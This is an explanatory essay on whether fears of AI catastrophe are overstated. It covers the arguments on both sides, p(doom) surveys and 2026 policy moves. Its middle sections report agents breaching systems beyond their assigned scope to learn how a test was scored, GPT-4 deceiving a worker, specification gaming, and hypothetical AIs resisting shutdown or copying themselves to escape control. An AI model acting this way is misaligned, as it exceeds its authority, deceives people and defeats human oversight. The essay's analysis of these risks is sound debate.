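# Whether Concern about AI Catastrophe Is Overstated, and What Overreacting Would Cost

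## The two possible errors, and who fears which

Since 2023, many AI researchers, company heads and public figures have warned that AI could kill everyone or permanently escape human control. Others, including some researchers, think these warnings are exaggerated and worry more about what governments will do if they believe them. Many on both sides expect AI to bring large benefits, especially in medicine. They disagree about how likely a catastrophe is, how much people would lose if those benefits were delayed, and whether holding AI back would make anyone safer.

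An *existential risk* is a risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. *AI catastrophe* means AI causing human extinction or an irreversible loss of human control. A cyberattack that shut a country's hospitals for a month would not count. *Frontier AI* means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. *Superintelligence* is AI that greatly exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. This is close to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's definition, which Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real—and what should we do about them?* (2025) quotes: a system that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest". The warnings of extinction are mostly about superintelligence, and only indirectly about the models people use today.

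### Two ways to be wrong

If the danger is either real or not, and the world responds either strongly or weakly, there are four possible outcomes, and two of them are mistakes.

| | Strong response | Weak response or none |
|---|---|---|
| **The danger is real** | People gain protection and pay for it with benefits that come later | **Under-reaction:** avoidable harm, at worst AI catastrophe |
| **The danger is not real** | **Overreaction:** people lose benefits and gain no protection | Benefits come on time and the warnings fade |

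*Overreaction* means restricting a technology more than its true danger warrants, so that people miss out on benefits. *Under-reaction* means restricting it less than that danger warrants, so that avoidable harm occurs.

Nobody gets to choose the row. Governments and companies choose the column without knowing which row they are in, and they pay for a strong response in both, since a medicine that arrives five years late is late whether or not the danger was real. Call that cost of delay C. Let p be the probability that the danger is real, H the harm that a catastrophe would do, and e the share of the danger that the response would remove. A strong response is then worth its cost when

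p × e × H > C

If p is 10 percent and the response would remove half the danger, it would cut the chance of catastrophe by five percentage points, which is worthwhile if five percent of H is more than C. Some people reject this calculation, either because they think no benefit can offset extinction or because they don't trust anyone's figure for p. But much of the dispute is about the value of p, H or C.

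The table is too simple in at least one respect, because its right-hand column doesn't separate under-reactions that people can correct from those they can't. The Irish Times' *‘I told you so’ will be too late*, a Financial Times column from September 2026, sketches three futures in which governments do little, as its author expects. In the first, the worries turn out to be grossly exaggerated and life goes on. In the second, a survivable disaster frightens governments into strict rules, as happened with British drug regulation in the 1960s after thalidomide, a sedative that caused severe birth defects. In the third, the worries turn out to be correct and there is no second try. All three belong in the right-hand column, but in the second, people notice the under-reaction and correct it. How much anyone should fear under-reaction therefore depends a lot on whether a survivable disaster would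 come before an irreversible one.

### What a strong response might be

Restricting AI development can mean very different things. A *safety rule* lets developers carry on if they meet a condition, such as testing a model for dangerous abilities before release. A *slowdown* is any measure that delays progress in frontier AI. Dario Amodei (2026), who runs Anthropic, a leading AI company, argues for a slowdown in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, but insists that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". A *pause* is a temporary halt, and a *ban* is a halt with no end date. *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (Barrett, 2026) describes legislation from Senator Bernie Sanders that would permanently outlaw superintelligence and set up a Cabinet-level department to police the industry.

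In practice, a safety rule is also a slowdown if the tests take months. David Sacks, formerly the White House's "AI czar", makes this complaint about pre-release testing, which he calls a "DMV for AI" after the American vehicle-licensing offices and their queues. (Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic* (2026), a partisan piece on his side, collects his remarks.) The plan in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* is even harder to classify. In it, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who lead the ChatGPT developer, propose limiting how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. According to News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026), the limits could change as safeguards improve and human capabilities grow. The limits would amount to a ban for a developer whose safeguards never improved.

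### From the pause letter to November 2026

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on dangerous technologies, published an open letter urging AI laboratories to "pause giant AI experiments". Two months later hundreds of prominent people signed a one-sentence statement that "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. International conferences in 2023 and 2024 made AI safety central, but by the 2025 Paris summit, as Brookings noted with approval, policymakers had moved away from existential risk. That year Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, stated the warning most starkly in the title of their bestseller, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

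In 2026 concern about AI spread to a larger and more unusual mix of people. *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), a March statement for keeping humans in charge of AI, is endorsed by the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, the Congress of Christian Leaders, the Institute for Family Studies and the Progressive Democrats of America. In July, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed a letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), whose wording is more careful than that of 2023. The signatories say that society "may need the option to buy time", and they ask the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for pacing automated AI development. They leave open when those tools should be used. One signatory, Shengjia Zhao, added that a bad implementation could make things worse.

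That same month, AI agents being tested at OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The break-in became the best-known example for people worried about AI catastrophe. Then, on 8 September, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old mathematician, resigned from Anthropic. He had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pretraining, the first and largest stage in making a model. IBTimes Australia's *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits* reports that he wrote that both companies were "gambling with our lives", and that those who build AI sincerely think it could wipe out humanity by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on making AI systems act as their makers intend, publicly agreed and put the chance of extinction within a decade above 10 percent.

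Some of Coxon's statements got less attention. He told CNN that current models pose no risk of extinction because they are not intelligent enough to outsmart people to that degree. Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'* reports that he also said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat competitors in his four months there. He feared what the pressure to race would do later. He raised the idea of a "temporary ban" on improving models, which this report calls a pause.

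Amodei's essay followed on 12 September. *Sam Altman, Elon Musk Back Anthropic CEO's Call to Slow AI Development* (Murphy, 2026) reported the same day that his two rivals, Altman and Musk, supported his call to slow AI development. President Trump rejected the idea almost at once, arguing that whoever wins with AI wins (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*). *OpenAI CEO calls for AI pacing* (ABC News, 2026) reports that Trump also denied playing down the risk and that Altman spoke of "walking a narrow middle path".

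Sanders and his allies unveiled their bill on 23 September. A day later, in *Statement*, Aguirre (2026) welcomed, on behalf of the Future of Life Institute, the calls for restraint that world leaders had made at the United Nations, and asked for practical solutions. On 29 September OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed a White House accord of voluntary safety commitments. *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes the accord and the launch of Team Human, a public movement for an international agreement to slow AI down.

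The midterm elections in November may matter more than any of the letters. In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, Rob Wiblin counts at least 250 House seats and 56 Senate seats for the Democrats, and guesses that AI was the fourth or fifth largest reason for the backlash. Wiblin is on the worried side, but he is realistic about the votes. He thinks an AI bill could probably get the 60 votes it needs to pass a Senate filibuster. Overriding a presidential veto takes 67 votes in the Senate and 290 in the House, which he thinks would be pretty hard to get without weakening the rules.

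In mid-November protesters called for a treaty between the United States and China to ban superintelligence. HeadTopics' *Manifestations Stop The AI Race* puts the San Francisco crowd at about a hundred, with rallies planned in some twenty cities. On 30 November the two leading companies made proposals within hours of each other. OpenAI published its proposal for limits, and Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, outlined a law on frontier AI. He called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", but wanted to "slow down enough to navigate it safely". According to The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’*, he also wanted the government to have the power to halt a model too powerful to contain easily, and said Anthropic had delayed training a new model by at least six weeks. These positions are consistent if a halt applies to one dangerous model and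 a pause to the whole field.

### Four claims that people run together

"The danger is overblown" can mean several things. It helps to keep four claims apart:

1. The warners exaggerate the probability of AI catastrophe.
2. Waiting would cost more in lost benefits than the warners admit.
3. The warnings distort policy, whether or not they are true.
4. Slowing down would not reduce the danger.

In the inequality above, the first claim is that p is small, the second that C is large, and the fourth that e is close to zero. The third claim, about distortion, concerns the laws that frightened legislators write and who gains from them, not any term in the inequality. None of the four implies another, except in the trivial case where there is no danger and so nothing can reduce it. People hold them in unexpected combinations.

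A column that GZERO Media published in September 2026 answers "Not really" to the question of whether AI could kill us all, and calls the rhetoric of AI leaders exaggerated, partly for financial reasons. Yet it also calls for an independent international body to govern AI, modelled on a global central bank. So a person can believe that concern about AI catastrophe is overstated and still favour more regulation than now exists.

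Amodei accepts much of the second claim. He thinks AI could cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years, and he writes that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. He nonetheless wants to slow down, and he rejects the first claim. His answer to the fourth suggests that whether slowing down helps may depend on when people do it. He says a pause in 2023 "made little sense" because people could have learned little about controlling dangerous models from the weak ones of the time, and he compares it to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He thinks extra time with the models of 2026 would be worthwhile.

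Whether a slowdown is a mistake may also depend on who slows down. Zack M. Davis, a former software engineer who spoke at the San Francisco protest, argued that if Anthropic or the United States stopped alone, OpenAI or China would pull ahead. Opponents of a slowdown make much the same argument, but Davis offered it as a reason for a treaty.

Sacks relies on the third claim. In May 2025 he said that loss of control and mass unemployment were "legitimate things to worry about", but that people were hyping them beyond the evidence. By October he was accusing Anthropic of seeking *regulatory capture*, meaning rules that a company shapes to its own advantage. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus (2026), in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, also thinks that talk of the end of the world has made matters worse. But his complaint is the opposite of Sacks's, because he thinks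 AI is already doing harm and carries many real risks.

The commentator Prakash Narayanan, whom Shapira interviewed in *There's ZERO Chance of AI Doom By 2050*, expects AI to be improving itself within a year. Yet he puts his *p(doom)*, the probability a person gives to AI catastrophe, at "literally zero" by 2050, because AIs will compete in a market where somebody has to pay for every data centre. He also sees a 5 percent chance that silicon bodies will have replaced all human ones by then, which many people would call doom. A p(doom) is therefore hard to interpret unless the person giving it specifies the event and the period.

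### Who stands where

Sacks and Trump mainly fear overreaction, and both expect China to benefit from American restraint. Stephen Messer (2026) gives the most optimistic version of this view in *The death of humanity*, where he says that the most magical age in history is coming, not the death of humanity. Andrew Sharp (2026), in *Some of All Fears*, considers anxiety about AI rational but the September warnings irresponsible, because they assume that people will be powerless to intervene.

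Yudkowsky, Soares, Coxon and the treaty protesters fear under-reaction. So does the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* calls even Anthropic's idea of best practice "woefully inadequate". Amodei and Altman say they fear both errors, and critics on each side suspect their motives.

Many people want action on AI for reasons other than extinction. Carl Franzen (2026), in *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*, is more afraid of people who use AI to oppress and kill other people. The psychologist Steven Pinker (2026), in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, distinguishes AI safety from AI doom. Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid* is by two writers who have spent much of their careers separating real environmental risks from apocalyptic ones. They distrust the doom estimates but still expect governments to deal with what criminals and states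 can do with AI. In July 2025, Brookings also put urgent harms ahead of existential risk, but it relied on the premise that AI agents were nowhere near doing AI research. A year later, the employees' letter reported that the leading companies thought they could be close to automating it.

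## The arguments that the danger is overstated

People who think the danger is overstated rarely reject the whole case for worry. They usually attack one step of it, and they don't all attack the same step. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, lay out the steps as the academic literature gives them. (Most of the group are philosophers; Uuk works for the Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 pause letter.) In shortened form, the argument has four premises:

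1. AI far more capable than people is coming soon.
2. Its goals may not be ours.
3. It could gain decisive power, enough to get its way against human opposition.
4. People would not correct it in time.

If all four hold, AI catastrophe is a real possibility and an urgent one.

The premise about capability rests partly on *recursive self-improvement*, an idea that I. J. Good published in 1965. An AI that is good at designing AI could design a better one, which could design a better one still, and the process might soon leave human intelligence far behind. The premise about goals rests on how hard it is to specify exactly what we want. King Midas asked that everything he touched turn to gold, and then couldn't eat. A *goal* here is the outcome that a system's behaviour tends to bring about, so the AI need not want anything in the way a person does.

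Some intermediate aims, such as staying switched on, getting resources and keeping the goal unchanged, help with almost any goal. Bostrom calls this *instrumental convergence*, and it is why people who warn of catastrophe expect a very capable system with a slightly wrong goal to seek power and resist being corrected.

The argument fails if any one premise is false. But those who warn of catastrophe claim only that it is a serious possibility, so a sceptic who shows that a premise is doubtful has given a reason to think catastrophe less likely, but hasn't ruled it out. A sceptic can also dispute only the word "soon". Someone who expects superintelligence in 2080 can accept everything else and still think that today's warnings are premature. The argument also covers only AI that acts against people's wishes. Swoboda and colleagues describe another route to catastrophe, in which people use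 AI to make weapons of mass destruction. That route requires neither superintelligence nor wrong goals, and many sceptics accept that some of this danger is real.

### Whether far more capable AI is coming soon

Brookings argued in July 2025 that apparently exponential growth always ends in a finite world, and that AI companies seemed to have found that ever larger training runs were bringing smaller gains. In an earlier survey of 475 AI researchers by a professional association in their field, 76 percent thought that scaling up current methods was unlikely or very unlikely to produce general intelligence.

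Later results count against the suggestion of a stall and the commentary's premise that AI agents were nowhere near doing AI research. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, estimates the length of the tasks a model can complete half the time, measured by how long they would take a skilled person. *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) put GPT-5, released in August 2025, at 214 minutes. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026) put an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, about the limit of what METR's tasks can reliably measure. On ARC-AGI-3, an ARC Prize Foundation test that people can solve completely, the best model scored about half a percent when the test came out in March 2026. By September, the best score under comparable conditions was 62.7 percent, according to the foundation's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

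The survey result is harder to judge, because researchers don't agree on what would count as general intelligence. Doubts about what the scores mean have also held up better than doubts about whether they would rise. In April 2025 the Knight First Amendment Institute published the most influential sceptical account, *AI as Normal Technology*, by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. They use "normal" to mean comparable to electricity or the internet, not unimportant. They argue that the easier a task is to score, the less it resembles professional work. GPT-4 reportedly scored among the top 10 percent on the bar exam, but the exam mostly tests recall, which language models are good at, and barely tests the ability to prepare a case.

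Independent checks in 2026 give this some support. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents the questions behind two unpublished research papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. The companies' own demonstrations are even harder to interpret. In May 2026 Google claimed that a team of agents had built an operating system from a single prompt for about $900. Kapoor, Narayanan and three colleagues pointed out in the newsletter *AI as Normal Technology* that the "single prompt" was many thousands of lines long, and that Google had not released the prompt, the code or the logs. But they accepted that the experiment adds to the evidence that agents can work on certain tasks for very long periods without getting stuck.

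Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that superintelligence is a coherent idea, since intelligence has no single scale on which to rank a person, a dog and a machine. Scott Alexander and his colleagues replied in the AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. The project also produced *AI 2027*, a much-discussed scenario in which AI improves itself very fast. Their reply cites a joke paper that uses the same reasoning to argue that no machine can be larger than a human, because size has no single scale either. It is hard to say whether Mozart was cleverer than Einstein, but he was certainly cleverer than a tree shrew. This reply seems right as far as it goes, because a concept can be vague in close cases and still be clear in extreme ones.

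A better objection is that AI may not have much room to improve on the best humans. Narayanan and Kapoor think few real-world tasks are like chess, where AI far surpasses people. They predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events or at persuading people to act against their own interests. Alexander answers that evolution had no reason to bring humans to the limit of either skill. Narayanan and Kapoor reply, in a September 2025 guide to their essay AI as Normal Technology, that biology never fixed human ability, because people think with tools, and AI is one of those tools.

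This is one of the few parts of the dispute that can be tested. In June 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues reported in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* that AI had beaten debate champions at persuasion and had been nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. Giving to charity isn't obviously against anyone's interests, so the result doesn't contradict the prediction as worded, but it does make the prediction look less safe.

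Alexander's group sees recursive self-improvement as the main point of disagreement. Clark (2026), a co-founder of Anthropic, also argues in *Import AI 458* that AI cannot be treated as a normal technology if it advances as much as he expects. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI's role in AI research to grow gradually, with no single moment of take-off. Alexander agrees that the growth will be gradual but denies that this helps. He says the face of Everest is continuous too, and you still wouldn't want to ski down it. They disagree mainly here about what better AI design could achieve. Narayanan and Kapoor think that redesigning AI systems would not remove the main obstacles to powerful AI, because those obstacles lie outside the systems, in the world where people have to build, test and use them.

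### Whether earlier predictions failed

Messer argues that the people warning of catastrophe have a bad record of prediction. By his account, they spent the decade to 2023 predicting mass unemployment, then switched to predicting extinction when the jobs stayed. He cites American unemployment of 4.3 to 4.5 percent through 2025 and most of 2026, and a March 2026 paper in which Anthropic's own economists found no detectable overall rise in unemployment among the workers most exposed to AI.

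The employment figures count against predictions that these jobs would be gone by now, but they are weak evidence about the risk of extinction, which would come about in a different way. Messer is also wrong that the fear of extinction began as a replacement for failed predictions about jobs. Brookings traces the worry about superintelligence through Good in 1965, the science fiction writer Vernor Vinge in 1993 and Stephen Hawking in 2014.

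There are better examples of failed predictions than the ones he picks. Vinge wrote in 1993 that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, but it had not arrived by the end of 2023. Narayanan and Kapoor note that many people expected AI to manipulate elections, which mostly hasn't happened, while few foresaw the harm that flattering chatbots do to some vulnerable users. They also describe a forecast of the years to 2026 that Daniel Kokotajlo, who later co-wrote *AI 2027*, made in 2021. He was eerily accurate about the technology but not about its effects on society. This record gives some reason to trust forecasts of AI's capabilities, but rather less to trust forecasts of how society will use AI, whether or not the forecaster is worried about it.

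Bremmer, whose September column for GZERO Media dismissed the prospect of extinction, adds older panics: scribes smashed printing presses, and newspapers feared that radio would overexcite children. These cases show that people often fear new technology too much, but they are weak evidence about extinction, because people can only examine the record if humanity has survived.

### Whether its goals would differ from ours

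Some sceptics think that a system clever enough to be dangerous would also understand what people value. Melanie Mitchell, a professor at the Santa Fe Institute, told El País in 2024 that she didn't believe a superintelligent system would fail to care about human values. Others think the fear comes from a misreading of biology. *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, a July 2023 essay by Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues, rejects the idea that more intelligent species naturally wipe out less intelligent ones. It gives the example of land plants, whose spread some 370 million years ago is thought to have changed the atmosphere and helped to kill three-quarters of all species, many of them presumably more intelligent than plants. The essay argues that natural selection is more likely to lead AI and people to depend on each other.

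The plants are an odd example because they show that causing an extinction takes neither intelligence nor hostility, and the warners' argument never relied on hostility. It relies on systems doing what their makers specified rather than what the makers meant. Brookings, though sceptical about timing, accepts this and gives small examples. Developers trained one program to collect points in a boat-racing game, and it learned to circle for points without finishing the race. When researchers asked GPT-4 to get past an online test meant to keep out bots, it falsely told a hired worker that it was a person with poor eyesight.

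The examples from 2026 are not small. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July were taking a test of hacking ability. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (METR, August 2026) found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through an unauthorised channel, although OpenAI had meant to keep them isolated from one another. About 700 of them joined the attack. As far as METR could tell, the attack's main purpose was to find out how the test was scored.

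On 30 July Anthropic disclosed something similar. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (July 2026) reports that three Anthropic models got into three real organisations during misconfigured tests, and that malicious software from one of the models ran on 15 systems. Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident in September. Later that month the UK's AI Security Institute published results from a simulation. According to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (September 2026), OpenAI's newest model, with its safeguards against hacking requests switched off, carried out an attack nobody had asked for, on targets outside its assignment, in 29.2 percent of runs. An earlier model had done so in 6.3 percent.

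A commentary from the University of Sydney attributes the Hugging Face attack to a gross failure of security at OpenAI and sees no sign of an emerging superintelligence. It argues that OpenAI's models simply optimised for the test they had been given, and that people mistake a security incident for an awakening because these systems talk as we do, which leads people to imagine they have minds.

This is probably right as a description of the event. But a system that pursues its assigned score by breaking into another company is a fairly good example of what people who warn of catastrophe mean by a wrong goal, and it requires no awakening. The reading also resembles what Swoboda and colleagues call the *argument from human frailty*, which holds that serious AI risks come from careless or malicious people, so we should fix the people and needn't study takeovers by superintelligence. They answer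 that if every accident counts as human failure, the claim is true of any technology and gives no guidance. To find out which human failures matter most, somebody has to study what the systems might do.

The incidents show that capable agents will act outside the scope people gave them, and that large numbers of them can do it together. They don't show any agent trying to harm humanity or wanting power for its own sake. The tests were about breaking into systems, so the agents crossed a boundary, which is less alarming than adopting a new purpose. The British comparison covers only two models in one simulated setting, which is too little to establish a trend, but it does count against the hope that more capable models will stay closer to what people meant without anyone making them.

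### Whether capability would bring power

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that we should measure power, which they define as the ability to modify one's environment, rather than intelligence. They reason that humans became powerful through tools and institutions without their brains changing much, and that AI adds to those tools. In a Carnegie Endowment discussion, Kapoor said that even capable systems depend on human and institutional choices for any power in the real world.

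Their evidence is that technology spreads slowly. They separate the *invention* of new AI methods, *innovation* (turning methods into products), *adoption* by a person or firm, and *diffusion* through society, and they find that something slows each one. They looked at about 50 uses of software to predict how individuals will behave, such as whether a defendant will reoffend, and found that most relied on decades-old statistical techniques. Caution is one reason. A hospital tool for detecting sepsis did well in its developer's checks but missed two-thirds of cases in practice. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so the tool was partly predicting what doctors already knew.

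Outside medicine and the courts, habits slow the adoption of AI. Electric power took nearly 40 years to show up in productivity figures, because factory owners gained little until they had redesigned their buildings and reorganised the work around it. By August 2024, 40 percent of American adults had used generative AI, but it accounted for at most 3.5 percent of working hours. Self-driving cars needed two decades of development, because they could not safely learn by trial and error. Much of what people in an organisation know is also not written down for an AI to learn from.

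Alexander's group replies that this describes the most cautious users, while the boldest determine how fast AI is adopted. One study found that 76 percent of doctors had used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, though no hospital committee had decided that they should. The users who matter most in the group's scenario are AI companies, governments and armed forces. A laboratory can start using its own model for AI research almost immediately. A teenager learns to drive in a few months, so the two decades of work on self-driving cars may reflect how inefficiently current AI learns rather than a limit on how fast anything can learn.

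The two sides are partly arguing about different things. In their 2025 guide, Narayanan and Kapoor say that their economic case and their safety case barely overlap, and that a reader can accept one without the other. Thompson (2026) considers whether AI is normal in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*. By Kapoor and Narayanan's account, he accepts the economic case but rejects the safety case. In their May 2026 reply, they wrote that "an attacker does not need to go through the slow process of organizational adoption". They base their argument about misuse instead on whether defenders can keep up with attackers, and on policies that would help defenders do so.

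This is an important concession, though they would say they always held the view. Slow diffusion is good evidence that AI will not transform the economy overnight, but it does little to show that a badly aimed or malicious system could not do great harm. The agents that broke into Hugging Face did not need businesses to reorganise around AI first, although one break-in is very far from decisive power. *AI is not normal technology* similarly argues that AI's effects may well arrive gradually at first, but that it doesn't follow that AI is continuous with past technologies.

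Richards and colleagues give more concrete reasons to doubt that AI could get that far. When one species has driven another extinct, they say, it has competed with it for resources, hunted it or changed its environment. AI currently does none of these on its own. It also depends on people to mine the metals, build the power stations, make the chips and lay the cables, so an AI that killed us would lose its suppliers. It would have no reason to consider killing us until machines ran the entire supply chain, and robotics is advancing more slowly than software.

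Swoboda and colleagues think this underestimates superintelligence. A system that plans and persuades far better than people could earn money, recruit helpers or gain unauthorized access to other systems. But much of this reply is true by definition, because a system that greatly exceeds humans at everything relevant could do these things. The dispute is over whether any real system would have such abilities. Swoboda and colleagues also tend to infer what a superintelligence would do from what it could do.

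The physical argument also has problems. An AI's dependence on people protects them only while it lasts. It gives the AI a reason to keep people alive but no reason to leave them in charge, and an irreversible loss of human control counts as AI catastrophe even if nobody dies. Richards and colleagues consider that an AI might manipulate people into building what it needs. They propose teaching the public about AI manipulation the way firms train staff to spot fraudulent emails. That may be enough against today's scams, but it seems inadequate against a system that persuades better than experts do.

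Bremmer objects that the account of how AI would end the world is vague, and he uses Coxon as his example. When challenged to be specific, Coxon suggested a new virus or a wave of hacking against critical infrastructure. Bremmer calls such events "crisis risks", which could cause panic and deaths without ending civilisation.

One reply to the demand for a script is that a weak chess player can be sure of losing to a strong program without knowing which move will do it, since a player who could name the moves could block them. This is a fair answer, but skill decides nearly everything in chess, and Narayanan and Kapoor deny that the world resembles chess in that respect. Also, nobody can test a route to catastrophe that nobody describes, or defend against it specifically. Bremmer's category fits well on the evidence so far, since everything that AI agents are known to have done in 2026 was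 a crisis at most. His objection is weaker against gradual loss of control, which needs no single lethal event.

### Whether people would correct it in time

Pinker once wrote that dealing with the threat of a malevolent, all-powerful computer is straightforward: "don't build one". Eric Schmidt, then a senior executive at Google's parent company, suggested in 2016 that people would notice an AI trying to wipe them out and would turn the computers off. (By 2023 he was himself calling AI an existential risk, though mainly because of malicious users.) Richards and colleagues argue more carefully that every step towards a dangerous AI, such as automating the supply chain or giving software control of weapons, is a *checkpoint* at which people can stop.

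Swoboda and colleagues divide the checkpoints into those before superintelligence exists and those after. They have little hope for the later ones, because a superintelligence would expect people to try to shut it down and would prepare, for instance by keeping copies of itself elsewhere. They see more hope in the earlier ones, but only if people can recognise a dangerous system before they finish it and then agree not to finish it. They doubt both, because new abilities have appeared in AI models without warning, developers understand little of how the models work inside, and no leading laboratory joined the pause that the 2023 letter asked for. The checkpoint argument also concludes only that people *could* prevent a catastrophe, which is consistent with the warners' premise that they *would not*.

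Narayanan and Kapoor think that people can keep AI under control from outside, by limiting what it can reach and do, even if nobody manages to give it the right goals. In 2025 they wrote that this "doesn't even seem particularly hard" and requires no scientific breakthrough. The incidents of 2026 partly support this view, since the failures seem to have been ordinary ones, such as misconfigured tests, that better security could prevent. But control may be easy in principle and still not happen reliably. OpenAI and Anthropic have as much expertise as anyone and every reason to avoid embarrassment, yet both failed to contain their agents several times in a few months.

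The companies' record of noticing incidents is also mixed. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, but OpenAI did not find that its own agents had probably carried it out until 20 July, a week after the attack had ended. Some of the breaches that Anthropic disclosed at the end of July went back to April. The companies did act once they knew. OpenAI contained the agents and paused part of its training for two weeks. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026) says that OpenAI later dropped a planned release because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope. This response was better than Swoboda and colleagues had reason to expect from the laboratories' behaviour in 2023. But the warnings of catastrophe concern systems that could stop people from correcting them, which these systems could not do.

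Richards and colleagues said in 2023 that their checkpoints would reveal when the danger was becoming serious. By that standard it is not yet close, because people still run the mines, power stations and chip factories. But the checkpoints are meant to show when AI could operate without people, and people might lose control of it well before then.

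## Whether probability estimates can guide policy

Many people who have weighed these arguments sum up their conclusion as a probability of catastrophe, or p(doom). Published figures run from zero to 70 percent or more. The spread comes partly from real disagreement and partly from people answering different questions.

AI Impacts, a research group, has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016. Its 2023 results appeared in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). It published the latest round in September 2026, from answers collected in December 2024. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, covers that round in detail. The Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit, also surveys *superforecasters*, people with an unusually good record of predicting other events, mostly in politics. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable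 to inform policy* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2024) gives the results of a tournament the institute held in late 2022. The institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a smaller project from 2023, in which 11 worried experts and 11 sceptics spent eight weeks trying to understand each other. Its *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports what a standing panel said in May and June 2026. The Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) gives Hubinger's figure.

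| Source | Who answered | Event caused by AI | By when | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* | 1,321 AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | No date | Median 5%, mean 16.2% |
| Portfolio | AI researchers, December 2024 | The same | No date | Median 10%, mean 18.3% |
| Narayanan and Kapoor | AI experts in the 2022 tournament | Extinction | 2100 | Median 3% |
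| Narayanan and Kapoor | Superforecasters in the same tournament | Extinction | 2100 | Median 0.38% |
| Forecasting Research Institute | 11 concerned experts, 2023 | Extinction or unrecoverable collapse | 2100 | Median 20% |
| Forecasting Research Institute | 11 sceptics, mostly superforecasters, 2023 | The same | 2100 | Median 0.12% |
| Forecasting Research Institute | AI experts, 2026 | More than 10% of people die within five years | 2100 | Median 2% if AI progress is slow, 10% if it is rapid |
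| Los Angeles Times | Evan Hubinger, 2026 | Extinction | Within a decade | Above 10% |

The estimates cover very different events. AI Impacts counts a future in which people survive but permanently lose power. The 2023 project defined "unrecoverable collapse" as either a population below a million or world output below $1 trillion a year, lasting at least a million years, so a prosperous world permanently run by AI would not count. The 2026 panel considered a disaster from which humanity might recover.

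The period an estimate covers also matters. A 10 percent chance is about 1 percent a year over ten years, but about 0.14 percent a year if spread evenly up to 2100. Hubinger is also much more worried than the 2026 panel, whose median expert gives a 5 percent chance by 2050 even if progress is rapid. That is half of Hubinger's figure, for a less severe event and a period more than twice as long.

Some estimates also depend on a condition. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) lists one from Marcus Williams of OpenAI, who reportedly put the risk of extinction at 70 percent within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown. It also lists one from Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, who put the risk at about 50 percent and gave no time period. Both estimates are higher than Hubinger's.

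### Who answers, and how to average them

For its latest survey, AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses of researchers who had published at six leading conferences and journals in 2023. About 10 percent replied, and 1,580 respondents remained after AI Impacts removed people it had invited by mistake. It thinks frontier AI companies are probably under-represented, because they publish less at these venues than they used to.

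Critics have long worried that the researchers who reply differ from those who don't, and in 2024 Scientific American ran a piece titled *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, replied in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that misunderstandings have led people to underrate the method. The choice of respondents can make a large difference. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the audience at a Harvard event on AI gave a mean of 50.5 percent to nearly the same question before the event began.

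Estimates also depend on how the question is worded. In the latest survey, the researchers gave even odds that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042. When they were asked about automating every occupation, they gave even odds by 2098. AI Impacts doesn't know why the gap is so large. If a change of wording can move a date by 56 years, it could easily move a p(doom) by several percentage points.

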